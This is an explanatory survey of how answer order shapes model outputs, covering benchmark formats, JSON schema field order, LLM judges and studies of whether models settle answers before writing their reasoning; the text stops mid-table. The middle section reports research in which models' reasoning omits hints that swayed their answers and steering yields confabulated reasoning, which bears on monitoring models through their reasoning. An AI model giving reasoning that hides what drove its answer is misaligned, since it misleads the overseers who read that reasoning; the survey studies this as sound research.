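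Whether a model reasons before answering also affects how much harder MMLU-Pro looks than MMLU. GPT-4o's score drops 16 points from MMLU to MMLU-Pro with chain of thought and 34 points without it. Comparing a direct MMLU score with a chain-of-thought MMLU-Pro score would mix the effects of different questions and a different format.

Parsing adds a little noise because the harness picks an option at random when it finds no answer in the reply. On a ten-option question, that guess will be right about one time in ten. When experts reviewed 120 of GPT-4o's errors, they attributed 5% to the model making no selection and 1% to faulty extraction.

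### Where a chain of thought raises scores

The difference between the two benchmarks fits a broader pattern. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, searched the papers from three 2024 conferences and found 1,218 comparisons of chain of thought with direct answers, spread across 110 papers. The average gain from chain of thought was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as tracking objects or sorting words, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, the average score was 56.8% with chain of thought and 56.1% without.

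They then ran their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets and found much the same. On MMLU, as much as 95% of the gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in either the question or the model's output. StrategyQA and MuSR, two datasets built to require several steps of ordinary reasoning, were exceptions, as many models improved on them too.

To find out which part of the reasoning helps, Sprague and colleagues split it into planning and execution. The model first turned a word problem into a short Python program as its plan. It then either gave the answer immediately, worked through the program step by step, or passed the program to a Python interpreter. On many datasets, having a plan explained only part of the gain from reasoning. Working through the steps added more, and using the interpreter usually gave the best results. This suggests that written reasoning helps mainly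 because it lets a model carry out and keep track of calculations, as in the worked example of 17 × 6 − 45.

These comparisons use answer-only prompts, so they do not isolate the effect of order. Chain of thought also uses more computation, and Sprague and colleagues argue that a fair comparison would give the direct method the same amount, for example by combining the answers to several prompts.

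Newer models may not write a chain of thought when the prompt requests one, which complicates the comparison. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, told Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 to think step by step on MMLU-Pro questions about law, physics and philosophy. On the questions that both models answered correctly, Haiku wrote a median of 392 tokens and Sonnet wrote a median of 4. A results table would list both models' scores as chain-of-thought scores, although Sonnet's visible output was usually just an answer.

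### Two JSON schemas

Many applications need a reply that another program can read, usually in JSON, a text format made up of named fields. The developer supplies a schema that lists the fields. These two schemas differ only in the order of two lines:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "reasoning": {"type": "string"},
    "answer": {"type": "integer"}
  },
  "required": ["reasoning", "answer"]
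}
```

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "answer": {"type": "integer"},
    "reasoning": {"type": "string"}
  },
  "required": ["reasoning", "answer"]
}
```

A program that looks up fields by name can use either result in the same way, but the two schemas are different tasks for a left-to-right model that fills in the fields in the listed order. Given "What is 17 × 6 − 45?" and the first schema, the model might write "17 × 6 = 102, and 102 − 45 = 57" in the reasoning field, and then it only has to copy the 57 into the answer field. Under the second schema, it has to produce a number right after writing the field name "answer". Whatever it then writes in the reasoning field is a post-hoc explanation.

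Some software also enforces the schema through constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break the format. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, write this as

p_constrained(x_t | x_<t) ∝ p(x_t | x_<t) · 1[x_t is valid]

where x_<t is the text so far and the last factor is 1 for a permitted token and 0 for any other. Under the second schema, the model cannot write "First, 17 × 6" in the answer field, even if those are its likeliest next words, because the software has set their probability to zero.

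Developers who want good answers tend to put the reasoning first. *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists "thought" before "answer" in its schemas for GSM8K, MATH-500 and MMLU. Few studies have directly tested the effect of reversing this order. Liang and colleagues reversed the JSON fields on questions about images and got mixed results. Yu and colleagues used headings instead of JSON. Qwen2.5-7B lost most of its accuracy under their answer-first template, which instructed the model to begin with "Answer:" and put no text before it.

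### How much a format costs

Neither of the two main 2026 papers on output formats swaps the fields. They ask how much accuracy a model loses by having to use a format at all. Fan gave GPT-4o-mini 100 problems from the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, and got these results:

| Output format | Accuracy | Median tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Free text with chain of thought | 60% | 752 |
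| API JSON mode | 51% | 436 |
| Long schema in the prompt | 34% | 852 |
| Forced function calling | 10% | 328 |

API JSON mode requires valid JSON but lets the model choose the fields. Its 9-point loss could be chance, since the test had only 100 problems. The long schema, at 1,774 characters, requires the model to restate the problem, classify it, list the known values, describe pitfalls and check every step before answering. Order cannot explain its 26-point loss, since the answer comes last and the model wrote more than it did in free text. Part of the loss comes from the elaborate instructions. In repeated runs, GPT-4o-mini averaged 62.3% with a simple prompt, 53.7% when it had to cover the same points in ordinary prose, and 34.3% in JSON.

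With function calling, the model replies by filling in the inputs to a program. When the developer forces a call, the model in practice supplies only those inputs, with no text before them. Fan attributes the drop to 10% to the model having no room to reason. That probably explains part of the drop, but a median of 328 tokens is far more than a bare number needs, so the model must have put something else into the inputs. When the call was optional, GPT-4o-mini made one on only 8 of the 100 problems and scored 57%.

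A cleaner comparison uses two short schemas, one with only an answer field and one with a reasoning field followed by an answer field. Accuracy is again measured on the hardest MATH problems and averaged over three runs.

| Model | Answer field only | Reasoning field, then answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.0% | 58.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 53.7% | 58.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.7% | 90.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.7% | 95.7% |

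GPT-4o's result is what one would expect if the reasoning field improves accuracy. The other three models' results are surprising, especially that of GPT-4o-mini, which did far better with only an answer field than with a forced function call. Perhaps these models worked through the problem outside the JSON object. Fan's scoring program would have accepted such replies, because it uses the last number in the reply when it cannot read the JSON.

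Fan argues that the long schema causes losses because formatting and reasoning compete for a model's limited capacity, so it affects only models near their limit. Sonnet scored about 89% with or without the long schema. However, it scored 60% and 63% in two later runs with the long schema, which Fan attributes to changes in the provider's service. That may be right, but the lower scores weaken the claim that strong models are unaffected.

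For Haiku, much of the loss came from the token limit. Its score fell from 88.7% to 52.5% under the long schema, but 49% of its replies had hit the limit of 2,048 tokens. With a limit of 8,192, it scored 84.0%. Raising the limit barely changed the score of GPT-4o-mini, which had never reached the original limit.

### When a reasoning field helps

Lee and colleagues tested ten models with JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, using short schemas that put the reasoning before the answer. All six open-weight models (models that anyone can download) lost accuracy on average. Asking for a format in the prompt lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and constrained decoding lowered it by another 1.6. Letting the model answer freely and reformat the answer in a second step raised accuracy significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and lowered it in 2.

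Three of the four closed models lost nothing on average when the format was requested but not enforced. One was Claude Haiku 4.5, which lost 36 points in Fan's test. The results are compatible because Lee and colleagues used a short schema and allowed 8,192 tokens. With Fan's own short schema, Haiku did slightly better than in free text.

In some cases the structured format beat free text, mostly on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. Olmo 3.1 32B gave a quick guess with no reasoning in 16% of its free-text replies, and a required reasoning field prevented this. Nemotron 3 Nano tended to open its free-text replies with a table of the solution, filled in before it had worked through the clues, but the JSON format made it reason first. So free text doesn't guarantee that a model will reason before it answers, and a schema can enforce that order.

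A reasoning field does not guarantee that the model will reason in it. Under constrained decoding in XML, GPT-5.4 Nano lost 59 points on MATH-500. It wrote much shorter replies and sometimes filled the answer field with a placeholder such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." It did not have these problems with JSON.

Some of the apparent loss in score from a format comes from the marking. Lee and colleagues first scored MATH-500 with a program that compared answers by fixed rules, and it rejected "10%" where the answer key had "10". When they used a language model to check whether each answer was equivalent to the key, the average loss fell from 10.1 to 6.6 points.

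### Reading and reporting a score

The same percentage can therefore mean quite different things:

| Format | What a correct answer shows | What else can move the score |
|---|---|---|
| Letter probabilities | The right letter ranks above the other options, with no working | Preference for a letter, habitual opening words |
| Generated letter | The model writes the right letter straight away | Refusals, extra words |
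| Reasoning, then a parsed answer | The model gets there when it has room to work | Token limit, parser, random guesses for unreadable replies |
| JSON, reasoning first | The model gets there while also filling in a form | Length of the schema, token limit |
| JSON, answer first or alone | The model gives the right value before any working in the object | Reasoning outside the object or in a hidden channel |
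| Forced function call | The model gets there using only the inputs to a program | Which inputs the program accepts |

First-token readout is a reasonable way to compare base models or to measure what a model can do in a single step, but it poorly predicts how well a chat model will answer users, who see the written reply.

*LFM2 Technical Report* is a good example of disclosure. For MMLU-Pro, it gives the exact prompt, the number of solved examples, the parser's rules in order of priority, the sampling method and the limit of 8,192 tokens. The evidence above suggests adding a few things:

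- whether the harness compared probabilities or read generated text, and from which position
- the full schema, with the fields in order, and whether the software enforced it
- whether the model could reason in a hidden channel, and how many tokens it actually wrote
- the share of replies that hit the token limit, refused or could not be parsed, and how the harness scored them

If the budget allows, it is also worth running the benchmark both with and without reasoning, as the MMLU-Pro team did.

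## Experiments on whether the answer is fixed before the reasoning is written

Reasoning written before the answer does not always influence it. On an easy question, a model may determine the answer from the question alone, and the reasoning would then be a post-hoc explanation.

Whether a model fixes its answer before writing its reasoning matters to people who monitor models by reading that reasoning. It also matters to people who use LLM judges, because a judge's critique may justify a verdict it had already reached. Some experiments change the prompt or the reasoning and record the effect on the answer. Others examine the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute for each token.

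### Hints that the reasoning never mentions

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) planted a bias in the prompt and checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned it. They either had the user suggest an answer or reordered the options in the solved examples so that the right answer was always (A). They tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 on 13 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, and the biases lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. Of the 426 explanations they reviewed that supported a biased answer, only one mentioned the bias.

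Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a professor's opinion or an answer in the question's metadata. Among the cases where the hint made the model switch to the hinted answer, they counted how often the chain of thought mentioned using the hint. It did so in 25% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. Both models date from early 2025, and the ones that Turpin and colleagues tested are more than three years old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current models.

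These tests show that the reasoning left out something that affected the answer, but not when the model settled on that answer. Suppose a prompt hints that 17 × 6 − 45 is 47. The model might settle on 47 at once and write "17 × 6 = 92" to justify it. Or the hint might make the model more likely to write 92, from which it then calculates 47. The reasoning omits the hint in both cases, but in the second case the written step produced the answer.

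### Cutting the reasoning short or corrupting it

A more direct test is to interrupt the reasoning and make the model answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* with a 175-billion-parameter model from Anthropic and eight multiple-choice tasks. On three tasks, including two sets of school science questions, the chain of thought changed the answer less than 10% of the time. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, it changed the answer more than 60% of the time. On most tasks, larger models' answers depended less on the reasoning.

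Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, applied the same idea to reasoning models, sentence by sentence. After each sentence, they inserted the marker that ends the reasoning and the opening words of an answer, then recorded what the model wrote next. This method, which they call forced answer completion, gives a series of answers A₀, A₁, …, Aₙ, where A₀ is the answer with no reasoning. The table shows how often the answer never changed.

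| Task | Qwen3-4B | GPT-OSS-20B, high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 97.7% | 87.3% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 58.6% | 56.1% |
| Writing a search query | 53.5% | 74.7% |
| Mathematics with a numeric answer | 19.4% | 9.9% |

The paper's headline result is that Qwen3-4B's answer changed on only 32% of questions, but this average hides large differences between tasks. The paper's title fits the results on choosing a tool but not those on mathematics, where about four in five of Qwen3-4B's answers changed. The average also seems to leave out changes that the model quickly reversed. Weighting the tasks by sample size gives about 31% without those changes and 37% with them.

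Datta and colleagues also found that Qwen3-4B wrote another 760 tokens on average after its last change of answer. But one can identify the last change only in hindsight. Suppose a model reaches 57 and then checks it by adding 45 and dividing by 6, which gives 17 as it should. The answer stays the same because it was right, but if the model had reached 47, the same check could have caught the mistake.

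Still, much of the later text seems redundant. When the researchers used the model's activations to decide when it should stop writing, they saved about 500 tokens per question and accuracy fell by less than 2%. Saving 1,000 tokens on the mathematics questions lowered accuracy by roughly 4%.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took questions that a model had answered correctly, changed one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. With Gemma 2 9B, the error led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of continuations on GSM8K, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard. The kind of error differed between datasets, so they also changed numbers in the reasoning for BIG-Bench Hard's multistep arithmetic problems, as they had on GSM8K. This led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time, about 16 times the GSM8K rate.

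Jia and Mu's conclusion that the model ignores its own reasoning on easy tasks goes a little too far. A model that recovers from a planted error may have ignored it, or may have noticed and corrected it, which requires using the text. The experiment cannot reliably distinguish the two. An LLM judge classified the continuations that avoided a wrong answer, and the share it labelled as silently bypassing the error ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on how the researchers worded its instructions.

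### Predicting the answer before the reasoning starts

If a model's answer is fixed before it writes its reasoning, its activations at that point should contain some trace of the answer. Researchers usually look for this trace with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations. The probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results. Because it does so little computation, its success suggests that the information was already in the activations in a readily usable form.

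Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, placed their probe at the last token before the reasoning, the colon in "Let's think step by step:". They tested five models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on four tasks with two possible answers. For each task, they averaged the activations of training questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted:

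w = mean(x | yes) − mean(x | no)

Here x is the activation. A new question's score is the cosine similarity between its activation and w, so a high score predicts "yes".

They measured success by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (some papers write AUROC). This is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen question that the model answers "yes" than to a randomly chosen one that it answers "no", so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table shows their results averaged over the five models.

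| Task | Probe AUC | Change in accuracy from a chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.996 | +1.2 points |
| Judging whether behaviour is acceptable | 0.996 | −0.2 points |
| Judging whether a sports sentence is plausible | 0.910 | +9.4 points |
| Logical deduction | 0.748 | +9.7 points |

On the first two tasks, the probe predicted the final answer almost perfectly before the model wrote any reasoning, and the reasoning barely affected accuracy. On logical deduction, where reasoning helped, the probe did much worse. Cox and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. This changed at most 20% of previously correct answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task.

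Reasoning can change a model's answer even when the model could have answered without it. When the researchers supplied a chain of thought with a mistake that implied the opposite answer, every model changed more than half of its answers on the anachronism task, even though this was one of the two tasks where reasoning helped least. Jia and Mu found that planted errors did the least damage on easy tasks, but their intervention was different. They changed a single step and let the model keep reasoning, so it had a chance to recover. A model has less chance to recover when the chain of thought it is given already argues for the wrong answer.

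Models trained to reason at length can show similar early signals. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes could predict if a model would call a tool, such as a search function, or reply without one. Before the first reasoning token, the probes' AUC was above 0.9 for both Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on both benchmarks tested. It dipped early in the reasoning and returned to almost 1 by the end. The decision predicted at the start matched the one predicted at the end more than 80% of the time.

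This fits the finding by Datta and colleagues that tool choices almost never change. Choosing a tool may also be a fairly easy decision. In one example, the user asks to hear a song and the only tool is a volume control, so the right choice is fairly clear from the prompt.

Other decisions form much later. *Why2Speak* (2026) probed the decisions of a model that can abstain from acting. Through the first three quarters of the reasoning, the probe's AUC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68, close to the 0.631 of a baseline that used only the text. It rose to 0.976 at the end of the reasoning. The baseline is a useful control because a probe can do well by picking up features of the question.

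*Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs on multiple-choice question answering tasks* (ICML 2026) found that, in three model families, activations near the end of each option carry a signal of whether the model treats that option as correct. The model therefore has a provisional assessment of every option by the time it finishes reading the question. The study also found less post-hoc reasoning on questions that require step-by-step mathematics.

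### Changing the answer by steering

A probe shows only a correlation. To test whether the signal affects the answer, researchers add it to the activations while the model writes, which they call steering:

x′ = x + αw

The number α sets the strength, and its sign determines whether the push is towards "yes" or "no".

Cox and colleagues steered models away from answers they had got right, using the probe direction w. This often flipped the answer, and in every case it flipped more answers than an equally strong push in a random direction unrelated to w. The comparison matters because random pushes also flipped many answers. The share they flipped levelled off at around 50%, as expected if the push had damaged the model so badly that it was guessing between two options. The gap between the two directions was clearest in the two largest models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which withstood random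 pushes better.

Steering also changed the reasoning. In one example, the model first judged a sentence about Lionel Messi correctly, but under steering it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and reached the opposite answer. Cox and colleagues call this confabulation. In other cases, the model stated true premises and then gave an answer that did not follow from them. The multiple-choice study also found that steering made models confabulate reasoning for whichever option the researchers pushed them towards.

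Two things limit what steering can show about when the answer is fixed. Cox and colleagues applied steering at every token after the prompt, including the answer itself, so it may have changed the answer directly. They acknowledge this and suggest a cleaner test that stops steering before the answer. Steering also had little effect on GPT-OSS-20B, the one reasoning model they tried. That model may rely more on its reasoning, or this kind of steering may work poorly on it.

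Esakkiraja and colleagues had more success with reasoning models. At the strongest setting, steering flipped between 11% and 79% of tool decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction of steering. A steering vector taken from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none. In the song example, Qwen3-4B replied without steering that it could not play music. With steering, it wrote that the tool only adjusts the volume, then gave reasons for setting the volume to 100 and did so.

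Qwen3-4B was also easier to steer when it reasoned than when it did not. On one benchmark, the strongest steering towards calling a tool flipped 62% of decisions with reasoning and 29% without. This difference would be hard to explain if the reasoning had no influence on the decision. Steering may distort the reasoning, which then affects the decision.

### Decodable early does not mean decided early

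A probe that predicts a model's answer before the reasoning is written does not by itself show that the reasoning is post-hoc. The probe may succeed because the answer is already fixed, or because the question makes it likely that the model will reach that answer by reasoning. Similarly, a person can predict that a working calculator will display 57 for 17 × 6 − 45, but the calculator still has to do the arithmetic.

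Cox and colleagues partly accept this. They think their probes find concepts such as "impossible", from which one can infer the answer, rather than a signal that means "my answer is A". Detecting that something in a sentence is out of place is a large part of spotting an anachronism, but a model that has done so may not yet have settled on an answer.

On the sports task, a probe predicted Gemma 2 9B's answers before the model wrote its reasoning, with an AUC of 0.956, but many of the answers still depended on that reasoning. Reasoning raised the model's accuracy from 77.8% to 89.0%, and replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed 52% of the answers it had previously got right.

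*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma et al., 2026) studied two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. It compared three ways of predicting the model's final answer partway through its reasoning: a probe, a forced answer, and a second language model that checked whether the text so far indicated an answer. Simple linear probes performed near chance, so the study used a probe that combines activations from many tokens.

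On MMLU questions, which mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answer were highly accurate from the start, long before the text indicated an answer. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative. On GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference between the probe's rate of improvement and the text-reading model's was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast between the two benchmarks was weaker for GPT-OSS-120B, with differences of 0.435 and 0.227.

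On one easy question, about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe predicted the answer with over 90% confidence before DeepSeek-R1 started reasoning. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The text was a poor guide to the model's confidence, but "performative" is a loaded word for it, since going through the options is also how one would check an answer.

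Another question asked for the output of a line of Python. The probe predicted the answer for Python 2 until the reasoning reached the difference between Python 2 and Python 3, when the text and the probe's prediction changed together. More generally, reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracking were about twice as common per step when the probe was not highly confident throughout. The researchers could not establish whether the written or the internal change usually came first.

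Another problem with probes placed inside the reasoning is that they may detect the next word rather than the eventual answer. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested this in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, using logic puzzles with several candidate answers. Qwen3.5-4B solved 98.7% of them after writing out its reasoning, but a probe applied before the reasoning began predicted its answer no better than chance. The probe was still at chance 16 tokens before the conclusion named the answer, but was right 85.7% of the time one token before.

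The researchers then looked at the moment just before the model first named a wrong candidate, at a point where it had not yet named the right one. They trained one probe to predict the candidate it was about to name and another to predict its final answer:

| What the probe predicts | Accuracy | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| The candidate named next | 96.6% | 23.4% |
| The final answer | 22.1% | 18.6% |

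A second model, Llama 3.1 8B, gave similar results. But when Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU, the final answer was easier to decode than the next candidate. They changed the model, the task, the positions and the type of probe at once, so they cannot tell which change reversed the result. Cox and colleagues probed the model before the reasoning, when it is not about to name an answer, so the problem is also less serious for their probes.

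Commitment can instead be defined by the answer a model gives when asked for it directly during its reasoning. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) counts a model as committed once that answer is correct and stays correct at every later point tested. By that standard, models usually committed only near the end of the reasoning, although probes could recover information about carried digits much earlier.

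### How commitment builds up

Forced answers show what a model would answer if it had to stop, which might be only a guess. Another approach is to let the model carry on reasoning from the same point several times and see where it ends up. Hou and Tang (2026), in *Many Solutions, One Answer*, did this with constraint puzzles that have several correct solutions. They cut a response's reasoning at 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of its length and generated 16 continuations from each cut:

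commitment = (continuations that reach the original solution) / 16

If the model had fixed its solution at the start, commitment would be high from the first cut. The table shows how far through its reasoning the median response first reached 90% commitment.

| Model | Puzzles with four solutions | Puzzles with six solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 40% | 70% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 50% | 70% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80% | 80% |

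Commitment also jumped around the point where the model first tried out an assignment, with wording such as "Suppose E4 = V2". The increase was 11 points for GPT-OSS-20B, 18 for OLMo and 44 for Qwen. One would expect this if the model were solving the puzzle as it wrote. The analysis was exploratory and used only 24 problems per model, so the percentages are rough.

In the same study, Hou and Tang could often predict a model's solution in advance without looking at its activations, even though the model's commitment to that solution built up during the reasoning. They wrote down a simple search rule, roughly "start with the item that has the fewest possible values", and recorded the solution it would find first. That solution matched the model's most frequent valid solution on 63% to 69% of new puzzles across the three models, compared with about 21% for a random guess.

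The models also needed the reasoning. When they had to give only the final answer, the share of valid solutions fell by 57 to 86 percentage points. Part of that drop may have occurred because the researchers also limited the reply to 48 tokens and supplied its opening words.

### Reasoning can influence an answer without explaining it

Most of these experiments ask whether reasoning influences the answer. Faithfulness is a different matter, as Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, showed by measuring both in the same models. For influence, they tracked the model's confidence in its final answer a_f after each reasoning step:

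cᵢ = p(a_f | q, r₁, …, rᵢ)

A flat line means the reasoning hardly changed the probability of the answer. To test faithfulness, the researchers used the same kinds of hint as Chen and colleagues and checked whether the reasoning acknowledged the hints.

How often models changed their initial answer after reasoning depended heavily on their training. Distilled models, which learn by imitating the outputs of a stronger reasoning model, did so in 65% of cases, compared with 25% for ordinary instruction-tuned models and 24% for models trained to reason by reinforcement learning. Earlier work had found little benefit from a chain of thought on most of the tasks, so these rates would probably be higher in mathematics. When the reasoning models changed an answer, they were more likely than the instruction-tuned models to change it to the correct one.

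The two measures often gave different results. Some distilled models became steadily more confident in the hinted answer as they reasoned but never mentioned the hint, so their reasoning influenced the answer but was unfaithful. On GPQA, in responses where the reasoning model QwQ-32B acknowledged the hint, its confidence in the hinted answer was high before the reasoning began and stayed roughly level. That reasoning was faithful about the hint but had little influence on the answer.

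This makes it risky to draw conclusions about one property from a test of the other. The hint tests of Turpin and Chen do not show that a model had decided on its answer before reasoning, and a flat confidence line does not show that the reasoning misreports why the model gave its answer.

### Reasoning written backwards from a known answer

The answer certainly comes first when developers have a question and a good answer but no reasoning, and ask a model to write reasoning that connects the two so they can train another model on it. The first model writes from p(r | q, a), with the answer visible, but the trained model will have to reason from p(r | q), without it. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the visible answer steers the writing by comparing the model's uncertainty about each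 next token with and without the answer. Telling the model not to reveal the answer slightly reduced the number of answer words in the reasoning, but raised measured dependence on the answer from 47.5 to 52.5 on the paper's normalised scale. Having the model first write an abstract plan, such as "calculate the ratio" with no numbers, lowered it to 33.3. Training on ordinary reasoning written backwards from the answer cut Qwen3-8B's score on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition from 70.0% to 33.3%, which the researchers attribute partly to a lack of competition mathematics in the training data. A version trained on plan-based reasoning from a specially trained teacher scored 44.2%. The gap between the two trained versions is better evidence about backwards reasoning than the overall drop, though AIME 2025 has only 30 problems and the special teacher may account for some of the gain.

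## LLM judges that score before or after they explain

People who use a language model to grade a text usually want both a score and a rationale, and the prompt has to put one first. This choice changes only the order in which the judge writes them, since it reads the text before writing either.

Most of the judges in these studies are prompted general-purpose models. Some developers train judges to write critiques, and others have the judge solve the task itself before it uses the candidate answer, but those designs change much more than the order of the score and explanation.

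### Reasons first made an older GPT-4 harsher

Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024), in *LLM as a Scorer*, compared scoring before explaining with scoring after. They grouped dialogues written by language models into 25 sets, each with at least one problem such as repetition or a contradiction. Four GPT models rated every set ten times per prompt, on a scale from 1 (no issues) to 10 (severe problems).

The prompts differed only in the output instruction. It asked for a score alone, a score followed by reasons, or reasons followed by a score, and it either described the JSON format or gave an example of it. These are some of the mean scores:

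| Judge | Instruction | Score only | Score, then reasons | Reasons, then score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo-0613 | Description | 4.03 | 4.66 | 5.78 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-1106 | Example | 4.51 | 5.49 | 7.66 |
| GPT-4-0613 | Description | 3.13 | 3.26 | 5.34 |
| GPT-4-1106 | Description | 6.74 | 7.69 | 7.54 |
| GPT-4-1106 | Example | 8.18 | 7.55 | 7.39 |

GPT-4-0613 scored about two points higher (higher scores are harsher) when it gave its reasons first, although the reasons were similar in both orders. Asking for reasons after the score barely changed its score (3.13 to 3.26), so the increase seems to come from the order. The later GPT-4 version scored slightly lower with the reasons first, and asking for reasons affected its scores more than where the reasons came. Adding reasons after the score raised its average by almost a point with one prompt wording and lowered it by 0.6 with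 the other.

Chen and colleagues suggest that giving reasons first leads to a more comprehensive evaluation. They did not compare any of the scores with human ratings, so the experiment shows that the order changed the scores but not whether it made them more accurate. The data don't show whether a typical set deserved a 3 or a 5, although one could argue that the harsher scores were better because every set contained a problem.

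The prompt also contained five special rules. One told the judge to prioritize the number of issues over their impact, and another told it to give more weight to aspects with significant issues instead of averaging across aspects. When the researchers removed the rules and rescored one set of dialogues, most scores fell and the differences between the output instructions shrank. Perhaps a judge that has just listed the issues applies such rules more fully. Listing issues may also make a severe score more likely, whether or not the issues justify it.

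### Explaining after the score can still help

*A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (Chiang and Lee, 2023) compared an LLM judge's ratings with people's. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) rated news summaries from the SummEval dataset and chat replies from the Topical-Chat dataset. People had already rated each text for four qualities, such as coherence and fluency. For each rating, Chiang and Lee sampled 20 responses from ChatGPT and averaged the scores.

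They measured agreement with Pearson's r, which is 0 when two sets of ratings have no linear relationship and 1 when one predicts the other perfectly. Averaged over the four qualities in each dataset, the correlations come to:

| What the prompt asks for | SummEval | Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| A score only | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| A score, in any form | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| A rating, then an explanation | 0.50 | 0.54 |
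| An analysis, then a rating | 0.52 | 0.60 |

Analysing first gave the higher correlation for seven of the eight qualities, all except the relevance of summaries, but Chiang and Lee do not consider either order significantly better. Their rank correlations, which compare only how the two sets of ratings order the texts, don't clearly favour either order. On SummEval each order was ahead on two qualities, and on Topical-Chat the published values for the two orders are identical to three decimal places for all four qualities, which looks like a copying error.

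The surprising result is in the third row of the table, where the rating comes before the explanation. The improvement over the first row must therefore come from the instruction, as in the later experiments by Sin and colleagues.

Chiang and Lee guess that a model that has to explain its rating tends to choose one that is easy to explain, and that such ratings are closer to what people would give. They did not test this, and the second row of their results suggests a simpler explanation. For that row, they dropped the words "score only" and asked an ordinary question, such as how coherent the text is on a given scale. ChatGPT still mostly replied with just a number, but its ratings agreed better with people's. Some of the apparent benefit of explaining may therefore come from removing a badly worded instruction.

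A comparison between "score only" and "reasons, then score" can therefore overstate the effect of order. On SummEval, about 0.15 of the total gain of 0.18 appeared when the explanation came after the rating. An explanation can also accompany a better score without having contributed to it, so improved agreement after a developer adds a rationale field doesn't show that the rationale describes how the judge reached its score.

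### The most likely score and the mean score

So far a judge's score has been the number it writes. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, start from the probabilities behind that number. A judge that has to give a score from 1 to 5 assigns a probability to each. The usual practice is to keep the most likely score (the mode) and ignore the rest. The alternative is to take the mean, weighting each score k by its probability:

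mean = Σ_k k · P(k)

They illustrate the difference with two responses to a request for a short story. The most likely score is 5 for both, so the mode gives a tie. The means are 3.84 for response A and 3.31 for response B, so the mean picks A. The following probabilities are invented, but they produce exactly those figures:

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 3.84 |
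| Response B | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 3.31 |

For response B, the sum is 0.19 + 0.30 + 0.42 + 0.80 + 1.60 = 3.31. The judge gives B a 0.19 probability of the lowest score, and a method that keeps only the most likely score, 5, discards that information.

Wang and colleagues used a scale from 1 to 9 and four judges from 2024 or earlier, GPT-4o and three smaller models, one of which, Prometheus 2 7B, specializes in evaluating other language models. The main test set was RewardBench, which has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. Its four categories are Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning. They also used 1,132 comparisons from MT-Bench on which the human judges all agreed. A model earned one point for picking the right response and half a point for a tie.

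The mean was more accurate than the mode in 92 of 120 cases, and ties explain most of the difference. When the judges scored RewardBench responses one at a time without reasoning, the mode produced a tie on 17% of pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama 3.1 8B. On those pairs, the mean was right 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama, while a tie counts as half correct, equivalent to 50%.

### Reasoning narrows the judge's scores

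The researchers ran each judge with and without a brief explanation before the score. The table shows the judges' accuracy on RewardBench, in percent, when they scored each response separately. Each arrow goes from accuracy with the explanation to accuracy without it.

| Judge | Most likely score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
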